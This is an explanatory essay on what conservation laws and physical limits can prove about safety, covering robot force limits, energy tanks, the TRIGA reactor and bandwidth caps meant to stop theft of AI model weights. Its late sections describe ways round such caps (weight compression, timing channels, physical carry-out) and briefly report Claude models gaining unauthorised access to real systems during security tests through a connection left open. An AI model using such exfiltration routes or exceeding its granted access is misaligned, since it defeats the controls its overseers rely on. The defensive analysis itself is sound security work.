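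A system is integrable, roughly, if it has enough independent conserved quantities for its motion to follow from them by ordinary integration. *Non-integrability of the n-body problem* (Maciejewski, Przybylska and Combot, 2025) proves that three or more bodies moving in a plane, whatever their masses, do not form an integrable system, even when the energy and angular momentum are held at chosen values. The theorem leaves out only the case where both values are zero, so it largely rules out extra conserved quantities that appear only at particular values. Since even point masses obeying one simple equation are not integrable, a computer running a neural network is unlikely to be.

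In a sense, many more conserved quantities exist. Each particle's starting position never changes, and in principle it can be written as a function of the particle's present state and the time elapsed. A full list of such functions would distinguish any two histories. But writing them down amounts to solving the equations of motion, so a proof that used them would still contain a dynamical model. Astronomers use a dynamical model to simulate orbits step by step. *Basic Celestial Mechanics* recommends checking the simulation against conserved quantities such as total energy, since drift in the total energy is a good sign of numerical error.

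Having only ten conserved totals for 10²³ numbers does not by itself rule out a safety proof. The wine glass near the spring was safe because the harm depended on one number, and energy limited that number. Most of the 10²³ numbers for a piece of silicon don't affect anyone's safety. But the few that do, such as the charges in the memory cells that hold the next command, can usually change without altering any of the totals.

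### How a small signal releases a large store

Harmful acts often need no more energy than harmless ones, so even a tight energy limit may not prevent most of them. For example, a nudge of 2 millijoules is enough to get the marble over the rim of the bowl, and it then hits the floor with about 83 millijoules. The marble already had the extra energy because the table is higher than the floor.

Physicists have long recognised that this kind of triggering matters. In *Determinism and Free Will* (1873), James Clerk Maxwell gave as examples a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". In a letter about how a soul might act on a body, he used the image of a pointsman, the railway worker who switches trains from one track to another. The pointsman need not add energy to the train, which can arrive with the same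 amount at either destination.

A reservoir gives an idea of the scale. A million cubic metres of water has a mass of 10⁹ kilograms. If it can fall 100 metres, its stored energy is

10⁹ × 9.8 × 100 ≈ 10¹² joules

or about as much as 230 tonnes of TNT. The command OPEN carries 0.64 microjoules, less than a billionth of a billionth of that. It changes the voltage on a transistor, which switches on a relay, which connects a motor to the mains. Raising a 3-tonne gate by 2 metres takes the motor at least 59,000 joules, and the water does the rest. At every stage the energy comes from a supply that was already in place, and the balance equation holds exactly.

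Something similar happened at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, on 7 April 2025. According to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025), the hackers opened a flood gate and let out 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone noticed. That comes to 7,200 cubic metres, which releases about 70 megajoules for every metre it falls. The energy in the hackers' commands was negligible by comparison. An authorised operator could have opened the same gate to lower the water level, so even a complete record of the gate's operation would not show whether opening it was sabotage.

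Moving the boundary does not fix the proof. If the designer draws it around the transmitter, conservation of energy correctly limits the output to 0.64 microjoules, but this does not limit the damage downstream. If the boundary also includes the dam, the reservoir's energy is inside from the start and the limit rises to 10¹² joules. The warehouse robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. A forklift's 15-kilogram propane cylinder holds about 700 megajoules, nearly four hundred times as much as the robot's battery, and the robot needs only a few joules to open the valve and make a spark.

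### Fagan's causal footprint

In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), Peter David Fagan of the University of Edinburgh derived an equation that makes the role of outside stores explicit. Fagan wanted to measure how much an agent changes its surroundings, including changes that it merely sets off, such as a large automated action triggered by flipping one bit. The equation tracks "structural potential" instead of total energy. Structural potential is a generalised form of free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do useful work. Unlike total energy, structural potential can disappear. Once the water from the reservoir has come to rest in the valley, its energy still exists as slight warmth in the water and the ground, but it can no longer drive a turbine.

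The derivation starts with a boundary around the agent, which can affect the outside only by way of that boundary. Fagan then considers the whole region that the agent could influence in the period of interest, given that nothing travels faster than light. (Within one second this already includes the entire Earth.) Potential enters the region as work done at the agent's boundary. Some of it leaks out at the region's far edge, some adds to what the region has in store, and dissipation uses up the rest. The amount that dissipation uses up is therefore

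work at the agent's boundary − change in stored potential − leakage

Much of this would have happened anyway, so Fagan subtracts the amount for a baseline that starts from the same conditions but has nothing flowing across the agent's boundary. The leakage is the same in both cases, because no effect of the agent can get past the far edge in time, and it cancels. What remains is the causal footprint:

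W_causal = W_port − ΔA_causal

Here W_port is the work the agent does at its boundary. ΔA_causal is the change in potential stored outside when the agent acts, minus the change in the baseline. Applied to the dam, and supposing for simplicity that an open gate empties the whole reservoir, the equation gives these results:

| What the agent does | Work at its boundary | Change it causes in stored potential | Footprint |
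|---|---|---|---|
| Sends OPEN to a gate that would have stayed shut | 0.64 microjoules | −10¹² joules | about 10¹² joules |
| Sends OPEN to a gate that was going to open anyway | 0.64 microjoules | 0 | 0.64 microjoules |
| Sends SHUT to a gate that was going to open | 0.64 microjoules | +10¹² joules | about −10¹² joules |
| Does 100 joules of work pumping water uphill, of which 80 end up stored | 100 joules | +80 joules | 20 joules |

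The work done at the boundary contributes almost nothing to the large footprints, so a designer cannot limit an agent's effects just by limiting the power of its signals. But if stored potential cannot fall below zero, the equation implies that the footprint can never exceed the work done at the boundary plus the potential that would have remained stored without the agent. To keep this ceiling low, a designer has to keep the stores small or prevent the agent from releasing them.

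Calculating a footprint is much harder than stating the equation, because the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and nobody can work that out from conservation laws. For the dam, working out the baseline requires a dynamical model of the gate, the other operators and the weather.

The footprint also fails the same-values test, just as energy does, because emptying the reservoir into an uninhabited valley can have the same footprint as emptying it onto a town while doing far less harm. To capture purpose, Fagan adds a mathematical operation that picks out the part of the footprint relevant to a goal, but someone has to supply the goal. Relying on a supplied goal is reasonable in a measure of intelligence, which was Fagan's aim, but it would not be enough for a safety proof. Fagan does, however, draw proposals for AI safety from the wider theory.

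### Ceilings that conservation can prove

The properties that pass the test put a ceiling on a total, or on something that the total limits. The properties that fail are usually choices among states with equal totals. Most systems have some of each:

| System | A ceiling that passes | A choice that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring with 0.5 joules | It never goes more than 10 centimetres from its resting point | It is to the left of its resting point at noon |
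| Drone with 500 kilojoules in its battery, in still air | It never lifts a 10-kilogram load more than 5.1 kilometres | It never drops the load on a crowd |
| Sealed cupboard with 3.3 kilograms of table salt | It never gives off more than 2 kilograms of chlorine gas | It gives off gas only when nobody is nearby |
| Cable that carries one 32-bit command | It never delivers more than 0.64 microjoules | It never carries a harmful command |

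Combining two conserved quantities can give a tighter upper limit than using one. The 2-kilogram limit on chlorine from the cupboard comes from counting chlorine atoms, which chemical reactions neither create nor destroy. Splitting that much salt into sodium and chlorine also takes more than 20 megajoules of energy. If the only source of energy is a battery like the robot's, which holds 1.8 megajoules, the cupboard can give off less than 200 grams of chlorine. This assumes that the cupboard contains no other chemicals, since a suitable acid and oxidiser could free the chlorine with their own stored energy. Limits on how hard a robot may strike a person rely on similar assumptions about what else is within reach.

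A designer can also alter a system so that the property that matters becomes a ceiling. Suppose the dam's owners replace the motor with a hand crank. Opening the gate still takes at least 59,000 joules, so if nothing else can push the gate up, a signal of 0.64 microjoules cannot open it, whatever the message and however intelligent the sender. The proof is as simple as the one for the marble. But it applies to every message, so when a flood is coming, the operators will have to send someone to turn the crank because they can no longer open the gate from the control room.

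## Limiting harm by limiting energy and force

When a moving robot arm hits someone, the injury depends largely on the peak force, which depends on the arm's energy at impact. Limiting the arm's energy therefore limits the injury, just as the spring's energy limited how far the mass could travel. This is true whether the software was directing the arm to hand over a tool or to hit the person. Engineers have relied on limits like this for years, in factories and in one family of nuclear reactors, and these are some of the strongest cases for basing safety on physics.

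### How fast an arm may move near a face

The main rules for robots that work beside people come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, describes four ways to run such a robot. Only one, power and force limiting, deals with what happens when the moving robot strikes someone, and for this the specification lists a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO copied these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations, when it revised that standard in 2025. The revision also stopped treating any robot as "collaborative" in itself. The term now applies only to an application, which includes the tool, the task and the surroundings as well as the arm.

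Zanella and colleagues convert a force limit into a speed limit by modeling the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass m_R and moves at speed v, while the body part has mass m_H and is at rest. The spring represents the body part's flesh and has stiffness k.

1. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum fixes that speed at m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
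2. The kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass.
3. If none of this energy turns into heat, it is all in the spring. A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/2k.
4. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

v_max = F_max / √(kμ)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces ISO's values for the face: a force of at most 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. For the robot, take the Franka Panda, a common research arm. ISO's rule of thumb, half the moving mass plus the payload, gives it an effective mass of 5.545 kilograms when it carries nothing. The reduced mass is then 2.45 kilograms, and

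v_max = 65 / √(75,000 × 2.45) ≈ 0.15 metres per second

At that speed the flesh absorbs 28 millijoules, about a third of the energy of the marble that fell off the table.

The derivation uses two conservation laws and some measurements of human bodies, but no model of the controller. It also leaves out the motors, which can keep pushing after the first contact, so the robot needs a separate limit on motor force. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how to check both limits on a finished installation. Inspectors may count only force and speed limits that qualify as safety functions, which must meet a stricter reliability standard. They must switch off any other limits or assume the highest force and speed the robot can reach, which in effect tests the robot under the worst commands its ordinary control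 program could give.

### When the person cannot move away

The formula assumes that the body part is free to recoil. If a wall is behind it, the body part behaves like an immovable mass, and μ becomes the full mass of the robot. ISO lowers the permitted force for trapped body parts, but Zanella and colleagues point out that its formula still assumes recoil. These speeds for the same arm, calculated from the force limits alone, show that the difference is large for light body parts.

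| Body region | Force limit, free to recoil | Highest speed | Force limit, trapped | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 newtons | 0.15 m/s | 65 newtons | 0.10 m/s |
| Chest | 280 newtons | 0.80 m/s | 140 newtons | 0.38 m/s |
| Hand | 280 newtons | 1.39 m/s | 140 newtons | 0.22 m/s |

For a trapped hand, ISO's formula would allow 0.69 metres per second, about three times the speed in the table. DGUV's test procedure avoids this error because inspectors fix the measuring device in place so it cannot recoil.

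A robot that cannot tell which part of a person it might hit, or whether that part is trapped, must always keep to the lowest speed in the table. Zanella and colleagues calculate that an arm could move more than ten times faster if it could recognise when the only body part in its way was a less sensitive one that was free to recoil. But the guarantee would then depend on the vision system never mistaking a face for a shoulder, and conservation laws cannot prove that it never will.

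### Where the limits come from

For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small probe slowly against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers, who reported when the pressure began to hurt. According to DGUV, the limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers had started to feel pain at or below the pressure that ISO allows. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and aim to prevent even minor injury, which is a looser standard than preventing pain. ISO doubles both kinds of limit for brief impacts, except on the head, because earlier experiments suggested that people tolerate at least twice as much when contact is short.

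Pain thresholds vary a lot from person to person. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests on 40 men in which the average force at the onset of pain ranged from 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the body part. At both ends of that range, the standard deviation was more than 60 per cent of the average. ISO's force limits run from 65 to 220 newtons, so a robot that stays within them will still sometimes hurt people. ISO wrote in the specification that it expected the values to change. DGUV's institute for occupational safety and the Fraunhofer research organisation have since measured real impacts to check the estimated limits. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that standards committees will consider the results in the next revision.

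The robot's side of the formula is also approximate. In the lecture slides *Humanoid robots*, Hoffmann (2024) shows measured impact forces that differed by 100 per cent where the formula predicted the same force. The formula ignores the arm's position in its workspace and its direction of movement, both of which affect how heavy the arm feels on impact. The conservation laws in the derivation are not in doubt, but a proof that used these numbers would be only as accurate as the numbers themselves.

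### Sharp tools and dropped loads

Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots, who asked at a 2016 conference on robot safety whether an application could count as collaborative if a force-limited robot was handling a knife. The answer depends on more than energy. Zanella and colleagues note that a needle causes sharp pain, while a foam ball delivering the same energy may cause none. If an arm pushes with the permitted 65 newtons on a point of one square millimetre, the pressure is 6,500 newtons per square centimetre, about sixty times ISO's limit for the face. Under the formula, the arm would have to move at less than 3 millimetres per second to stay within the pressure limit. ISO therefore has good reason to treat only whole applications, and not arms, as collaborative.

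A robot arm can also hurt someone by dropping its load. A 3-kilogram workpiece that falls 1 metre lands with 29 joules of energy, more than 400 times the kinetic energy the arm may have near a face. Opening the gripper takes almost no energy, so this is another case where a small signal releases a larger amount of stored energy. DGUV advises against large, angular or heavy workpieces in this kind of installation, and says the layout should keep the robot away from people's heads altogether.

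These precautions rely on an installer who wants to protect people. ISO 10218-2 excludes military and law-enforcement robots (ISO, 2025), so the limits don't apply to a machine built to cause injury.

### Energy tanks

A speed limit deals with a single collision. Engineers also want a limit on everything a robot does to its surroundings over the course of a task, and for this they use a property called passivity. A machine is passive if it cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. A wind-up toy is passive, but a robot arm connected to the mains usually isn't, as seen by whoever is touching it, because the controller can keep drawing energy and passing it on. In symbols, with S for the stored energy, a passive machine satisfies

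S(later) − S(start) ≤ energy received from the surroundings

This is a balance equation with nothing produced inside and an allowance for friction.

Passivity is attractive because the designer needs no detailed model of what the robot will touch. Joining two passive systems cannot cause a growing oscillation, such as an arm hitting a surface harder and harder. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that any robot that is not passive can be made unstable by contact with some passive object.

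An energy tank makes a robot passive whatever its controller does. Despite the name, it is only a running balance in the control software, and it works like a prepaid card:

- The designer loads a budget, for instance 1 joule.
- The controller sends a command to the motors. After each short interval, the software multiplies the torque at each joint by the angle through which the joint turned, which gives the energy the motors have put in. A torque of 2 newton-metres over 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) costs 0.1 joules, and the software subtracts this from the balance.
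- When the balance is nearly zero, the software refuses further commands and sets the motor torque to zero. With a 1-joule budget, that happens after about ten such movements.

The combined energy of the robot and the tank can then rise by no more than the energy the surroundings supply. The proof holds for any command, including one from a neural network that nobody understands.

Refusing a command can be dangerous. If an arm is holding something up, setting the torque to zero lets the object fall. Some designs therefore reduce commands instead of refusing them. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) describes a tank that scales each command down before the motors carry it out. Suppose the tank has 0.5 joules left, and a command would use 100 watts for a hundredth of a second, or 1 joule. The software halves the command. If the designer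 has also capped the power at 20 watts, the software cuts the command to a fifth of its original power.

### Learned policies behind a tank

Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, tried this on a policy (a learned rule for turning sensor readings into commands) that others had built. The policy opened a door with a simulated seven-jointed arm. They ran it 100 times and filled the tank with the most energy it had used. Then they disturbed the arm with an outside force. Without the tank, the policy could use any amount of energy to resist the disturbance. Adding the tank limited its energy use to the budget, without the researchers retraining the policy or looking inside it.

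In a second simulation, a policy learned to balance a pendulum upright by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. The researchers trained one version with a tank and one without. Both reached about the same score, but the version without a tank consumed up to almost 50 times as much energy during training. The tank slowed learning because each attempt ended when the tank ran out of energy.

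In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) chose a task that requires contact: a robot had to find its way out of a maze by touch, without pressing on anything with more than 40 newtons of force. A policy trained without energy limits got out in every simulated run. The researchers then set an energy budget of 6 joules and a power cap of 0.5 watts, and tested each policy 100 times for each of three training runs. The policy trained without energy limits persistently exceeded the power cap. Once the researchers put a filter based on an energy tank between the policies and the motors, none of the policies exceeded the budget or the cap.

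However, one policy exceeded the 40-newton force limit twice with the filter on. The filter had kept energy within its guaranteed limit, but it did not guarantee a limit on force. On a real arm, the three policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine of their runs, while the one trained without them failed one of its three runs by pushing too hard at a turn. The paper is inconsistent about whether the filter was on during the failed run, so the failure is weak evidence about what filters can do.

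Engineers have begun to apply the same idea to much larger models. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) places a passivity check, with an energy tank, behind a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The check covers every movement the model proposes, even a random one. The paper does not present passivity as a complete solution to contact safety, and its system monitors force separately.

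### The dispute over filling the tank

Califano and colleagues accept the theorem but doubt that it provides much safety. The proof works for any finite budget. A designer could load the tank with the 1.8 megajoules in the warehouse robot's battery, and the robot would be formally passive but could still break someone's arm. The tank has no effect on the commands until it runs low, and the robot may release the whole budget in a fraction of a second. In the basic design, the tank refills when outside forces drive the motors backwards, so even a modest budget can grow during a task. A walking robot needs a steady supply of energy, so a higher-level program has to keep topping up the tank, and safety then depends on that program's decisions.

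One reply is to give the tank only as much energy as the task needs. Zanella and colleagues therefore measured how much energy the door-opening policy used before setting its budget, and they changed the accounting so that the tank could never refill. An empty tank is then a useful warning that the task is not going as usual. But the budget is based on the task, and opening a heavy door may take far more energy than a person can safely absorb.

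Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, instead start from what a person can absorb and use the tank to enforce ISO's limit. This answers the objection more directly, but it allows very little energy. The 28 millijoules that a face can absorb are not enough to lift a 1-kilogram part 3 millimetres. Unless the designer accounts for gravity separately, the tank will need refilling during almost any job, and the proof must cover the refilling rules as well as the initial energy budget.

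Like Zhang and colleagues, other designers limit power as well as energy, which prevents a sudden release of energy. The 2026 review by Zanella and colleagues describes one recent design that can strictly enforce an upper limit on energy or on power, but not on both at once. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (2026) describes a method that limits only the energy of motion towards a specified point of contact, so the arm can still move quickly in other directions. The method's guarantee requires knowing where the person is.

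Passivity alone does not guarantee safety, as critics say. But an energy tank with a small budget, a power cap and strict refilling rules can support a guarantee that limits how much energy an unverified policy can put into its surroundings. That guarantee does not cover harm a robot can do with a few millijoules, such as by pressing the wrong button.

### A reactor that limits its own power

The idea of basing safety on laws of nature is older than these robots. In 1956 the physicist Edward Teller wanted a research reactor that would be safe even with inexperienced operators. Reactors of the time relied on control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction, but an operator could pull the rods out or disable the system that dropped them back in. Teller, Freeman Dyson and their colleagues at the company General Atomic designed a reactor, the TRIGA, to survive the sudden removal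 of its rods. General Atomic and its successor installed 66 of them in 24 countries.

A reactor runs steadily when each fission (the splitting of a uranium nucleus) leads, on average, to exactly one more. The neutrons that sustain the reaction are much more likely to split uranium-235 when they move slowly, and they slow down by colliding with hydrogen atoms. In many reactors this hydrogen is in the cooling water around the fuel, but in a TRIGA reactor most of it is in the fuel, a solid mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride.

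When the fuel heats up, its hydrogen atoms vibrate faster. A neutron that hits one may gain speed instead of losing it, which makes it more likely to leave the fuel without splitting an atom. The reaction therefore weakens as soon as the fuel is hot, before the heat reaches the water and without a sensor or an operator doing anything. Each extra degree Celsius reduces the average number of further fissions that each fission causes by roughly 0.01 per cent.

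Operators use this effect to produce pulses. They fire a control rod out of the core with compressed air, so that each fission leads to, say, 2.1 per cent more than one further fission. About 0.7 per cent of neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. The remaining excess of 1.4 per cent makes the power multiply within thousandths of a second. After the fuel has warmed by 140 degrees, it has cancelled that excess and the power peaks. The fuel warms by roughly another 140 degrees as the power falls. In general,

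temperature rise ≈ 2 × excess / reduction per degree = 2 × 1.4 / 0.01 = 280 degrees

The strongest pulses reach 22,000 megawatts, more than a thousand times the steady output of the most powerful TRIGA. They last only a few thousandths of a second and release on the order of 100 megajoules, about as much as burning 2.5 kilograms of plastic. One reactor of this type in Japan had fired more than 3,000 pulses by 2006.

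No operator, however clever or malicious, can change how the hydrogen behaves. In that respect the TRIGA is a better example than the energy tank, which is a program that someone could rewrite. But conservation of energy contributes very little to the guarantee. Complete fission of 2 kilograms of uranium-235 would release about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ joules, over a million times as much as the pulse, and conservation laws permit either outcome. They also permitted the Chernobyl accident of 1986, in a reactor where boiling of the cooling water strengthened the reaction instead of weakening it. The TRIGA's guarantee depends mainly on a dynamical model of one particular fuel, which physicists derived from theory and confirmed by measurement. The model describes how the fuel responds to heat and does not include the operator's intentions.

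The guarantee holds only if the designers limit how much fuel the core holds and how strongly each rod can affect it, and if someone makes sure that nobody adds more fuel or substitutes a different kind. With four times the excess, the formula gives a rise of about 1,120 degrees, and at around 1,150 degrees the hydrogen can come out of the fuel with enough pressure to burst its metal casing. The fuel's response to heat also doesn't protect it from theft. An unused fuel element weighs only a few kilograms, and lifting it out of a storage rack takes less energy than climbing one step of a staircase.

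## Limiting what an AI system can copy, compute or steer

Stealing an AI model takes even less energy than lifting a fuel element out of a rack, because the thief only has to copy a file. Most of a modern AI system's capability is in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A leading model's weights fill roughly a terabyte (10¹² bytes) or more, so a defender can slow the theft by limiting the speed of the building's outgoing connections.

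Information theory and thermodynamics limit what an AI system can copy, compute or steer, however intelligent it is. Some of these limits are so loose that they rule out almost nothing, and even the tight ones allow many harmful acts.

### Moving a terabyte through a narrow channel

If a channel carries at most C bytes a second, a file of N bytes needs at least N/C seconds to get through. This is because n bits can form at most 2ⁿ different messages, so a receiver that has seen n bits can tell at most 2ⁿ possible files apart, however clever the sender and receiver are.

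| What leaves | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1 terabyte | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| The same weights, compressed 16 times | 17 hours | 72 days |
| The same weights, compressed 100 times | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| A message of 1 kilobyte | 0.001 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this bound in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), because weights are far larger than the emails or source code that hackers usually steal. A strict enough cap on uploads would keep the weights in even if attackers had taken over every server behind it. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

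The bottom row of the table shows the main weakness. A kilobyte holds about 170 words of English, enough for a list of passwords or an order to a hired accomplice, and the command that opened the dam's gate needed only four bytes. A cap that allows ordinary messages can't stop messages this short, so the bound protects very little besides large files.

Even for large files, N has to be the size of the smallest version useful to the thief, which may be much smaller than the file on disk. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimated that attackers willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink its weights by 16 to 100 times. The paper tested 16-fold compression on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger figures are projections.

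Brown and colleagues also use a simple model to estimate how much the delay helps, assuming the defender has a fixed chance of detecting the theft each day. If that chance is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 3.2 years has about one chance in 100,000 of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 raises the thief's chance to nearly one in two. The minimum time is proven, but these odds also depend on an estimate of how likely the defenders are to detect the theft.

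A thief who already has most of the model needs to copy even less data. Companies often adapt a public model by adding a small file of adjustments, and *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post about Rinberg and colleagues' research, gives the size of such files as 10 to 200 megabytes. At the 0.7 gigabytes a day that a small team sends out in normal work, a thief could copy one out in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

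### How low the cap can go

The cap must let the system's normal output through. The same post estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day, or 12 megabytes a second. With a cap at that level, stealing a terabyte would take only about a day. The table's cap of 10 kilobytes a second would suit a model that a few researchers use internally, but it is more than a thousand times too low for a popular chatbot.

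A reader of the post objected that thieves who filled the whole connection would cut off every customer, and that somebody would notice. The person who replied agreed. Thieves who want to stay hidden can use only a fraction of the connection, so the theft takes longer than the minimum time. But if they can finish before anyone reacts, being noticed doesn't matter to them.

Rinberg and colleagues want to lower the cap by compressing the text before it leaves. They compressed chat transcripts to about 9 per cent of their original size by using a language model to predict each next word. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more concisely reduced this to about 3 per cent on mathematics and coding problems. If text were compressed to 10 per cent of its size, the cap could fall to 1.2 megabytes a second, and stealing a terabyte would take ten days instead of one. Compressing the weights by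 a factor of 16 would then cut the time to about 15 hours.

Their most extreme scheme needs only ten bits to leave the protected side. A weaker model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer to a problem and asks a stronger one, Claude Opus, ten yes/no questions about it, each answered with one bit. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, Haiku got between 7 and 72 per cent right with these answers, depending on the test. These figures overstate Opus's contribution, because Opus was given the reference solution and because Haiku also improves when it answers its own questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 23 per cent with Opus's answers and 19 per cent with its own. The scheme is not yet reliable enough to replace ordinary replies.

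Tightening the cap in this way slows theft but doesn't control the content of the model's answers. According to the post, compression does not prevent dangerous queries. The cap also allows all the answers that paying customers receive, and a rival can train a model on them. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations usually perform significantly worse than the original, but the counting argument doesn't guarantee this.

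### Bandwidth limits in practice

Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the model's weights. If monitoring detects unusual traffic, security systems can block it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough, over time, that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The controls were meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, among others, but not attackers working for nation states or insiders with access to the weights.

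Later documents describe stricter controls but still no guarantee. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the limits make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would enforce the cap physically. It proposes defences against an operation with about a thousand experts and a budget of up to a billion dollars. Computers that use the weights would sit in an enclave with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, meant to hold even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions might make it infeasible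 to train a model across several sites, because such training moves a great deal of data between them.

A cap covers only the channels somebody has listed, just as the robot's energy limit covered only the listed inflows. Someone who carries a one-terabyte drive out the door in a minute has moved data at about 17 gigabytes a second. Computers also leak information through radio emissions and the electricity they draw, so the draft standard calls for radio shielding and filtered power. Even a connection that carries only approved messages can leak, because the sender can encode extra bits in the timing of the messages, which counting the bytes in each message would miss.

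Ordinary mistakes can also open a channel. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but someone at an outside testing company had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. A theorem about the planned channels would still have been true, but it would not have prevented the access because the open connection was not in the plan.

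### What a gigawatt could compute

A limit on computing could in principle restrain a system that never sends anything out, and physics does set one. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must produce heat. Before a bit is erased it may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere else, in the disordered motion of the surroundings. The minimum heat per erased bit is

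k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A data centre that draws one gigawatt could therefore erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second, far more than real chips can manage. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or somewhat more than a kilowatt with its share of the cooling and networking. A gigawatt can run somewhat under a million of them, for a total of roughly 10²¹ operations a second. Newer chips do a few times better, so the gap is a factor of very roughly 10⁸ if each operation erases one bit.

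At Landauer's limit, the same 10²¹ operations would need only 3 watts if each erased one bit. An arithmetic operation on a real chip erases many bits, but even at a thousand bits each, 3 kilowatts would be enough, about as much as an electric kettle uses. A proof that relied only on Landauer's limit to keep a system below the capacity of today's largest data centres would therefore have to limit that system to about 3 kilowatts. Low power doesn't rule out intelligence either. The human brain uses about 20 watts, as Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*.

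Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, uses the same limit to argue that the heat released by processing information forces any agent to think in discrete symbols. But the limit would allow an agent running on one kilowatt to erase 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second, enough to overwrite a terabyte of weights more than 40 billion times a second. It is hard to see how a limit that loose could force an agent to think in any particular way.

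### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer could in principle avoid it by erasing nothing. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so you can't tell from a 0 which inputs produced it, and the lost information turns into heat. A reversible gate keeps a copy of its inputs with the result, so running it has no minimum heat.

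The kept copies would soon fill the memory, but Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 how to clear them without erasing them. The computer works out the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the working space to blank and leaves only the copied answer. If the machine runs slowly enough, it can give off as little heat as its designer likes.

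Takahashi and Hayashi give a short proof that learning can avoid the limit in the same way. Their learner starts with n bits of data and n blank bits of memory, and flips each blank bit whose counterpart in the data is a 1. The memory then holds a complete copy of the data. Flipping the same bits again would make it blank, so the step is reversible and has no minimum heat. But blank memory is a resource, like a charged battery, and a proof that leaves its supply outside the boundary will make learning look as if it needs no energy. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore apply Landauer's limit only to systems that reuse their memory and whose energy accounts include the energy used to clear it.

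Today's AI chips are not reversible, so this loophole doesn't affect what current systems can compute. But a guarantee meant to hold against any machine that physics allows cannot assume that the adversary's computer erases bits.

### Guessing a 256-bit key

Landauer's limit does rule something out when a task needs enough steps. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier applied it to guessing keys in *Applied Cryptography* (1996). A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, and someone who tries them one after another will need to go through half of them on average. If each guess erases at least one bit, the search takes

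5.8 × 10⁷⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁵⁶ joules

The Sun would need 1.4 × 10²² years to put out that much energy, about a trillion times the age of the universe. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin would cut that time by a factor of only 100.

The limit is as far from real chips here as it was for the data centre, but the gap matters much less when the key is long. Each additional bit doubles the search, so a factor of 10⁸ equals about 27 bits of key, and a 256-bit key would still be secure against guessing with 27 fewer bits. The limit gives a 64-bit key no useful protection, because the minimum energy for guessing one is about 0.03 joules.

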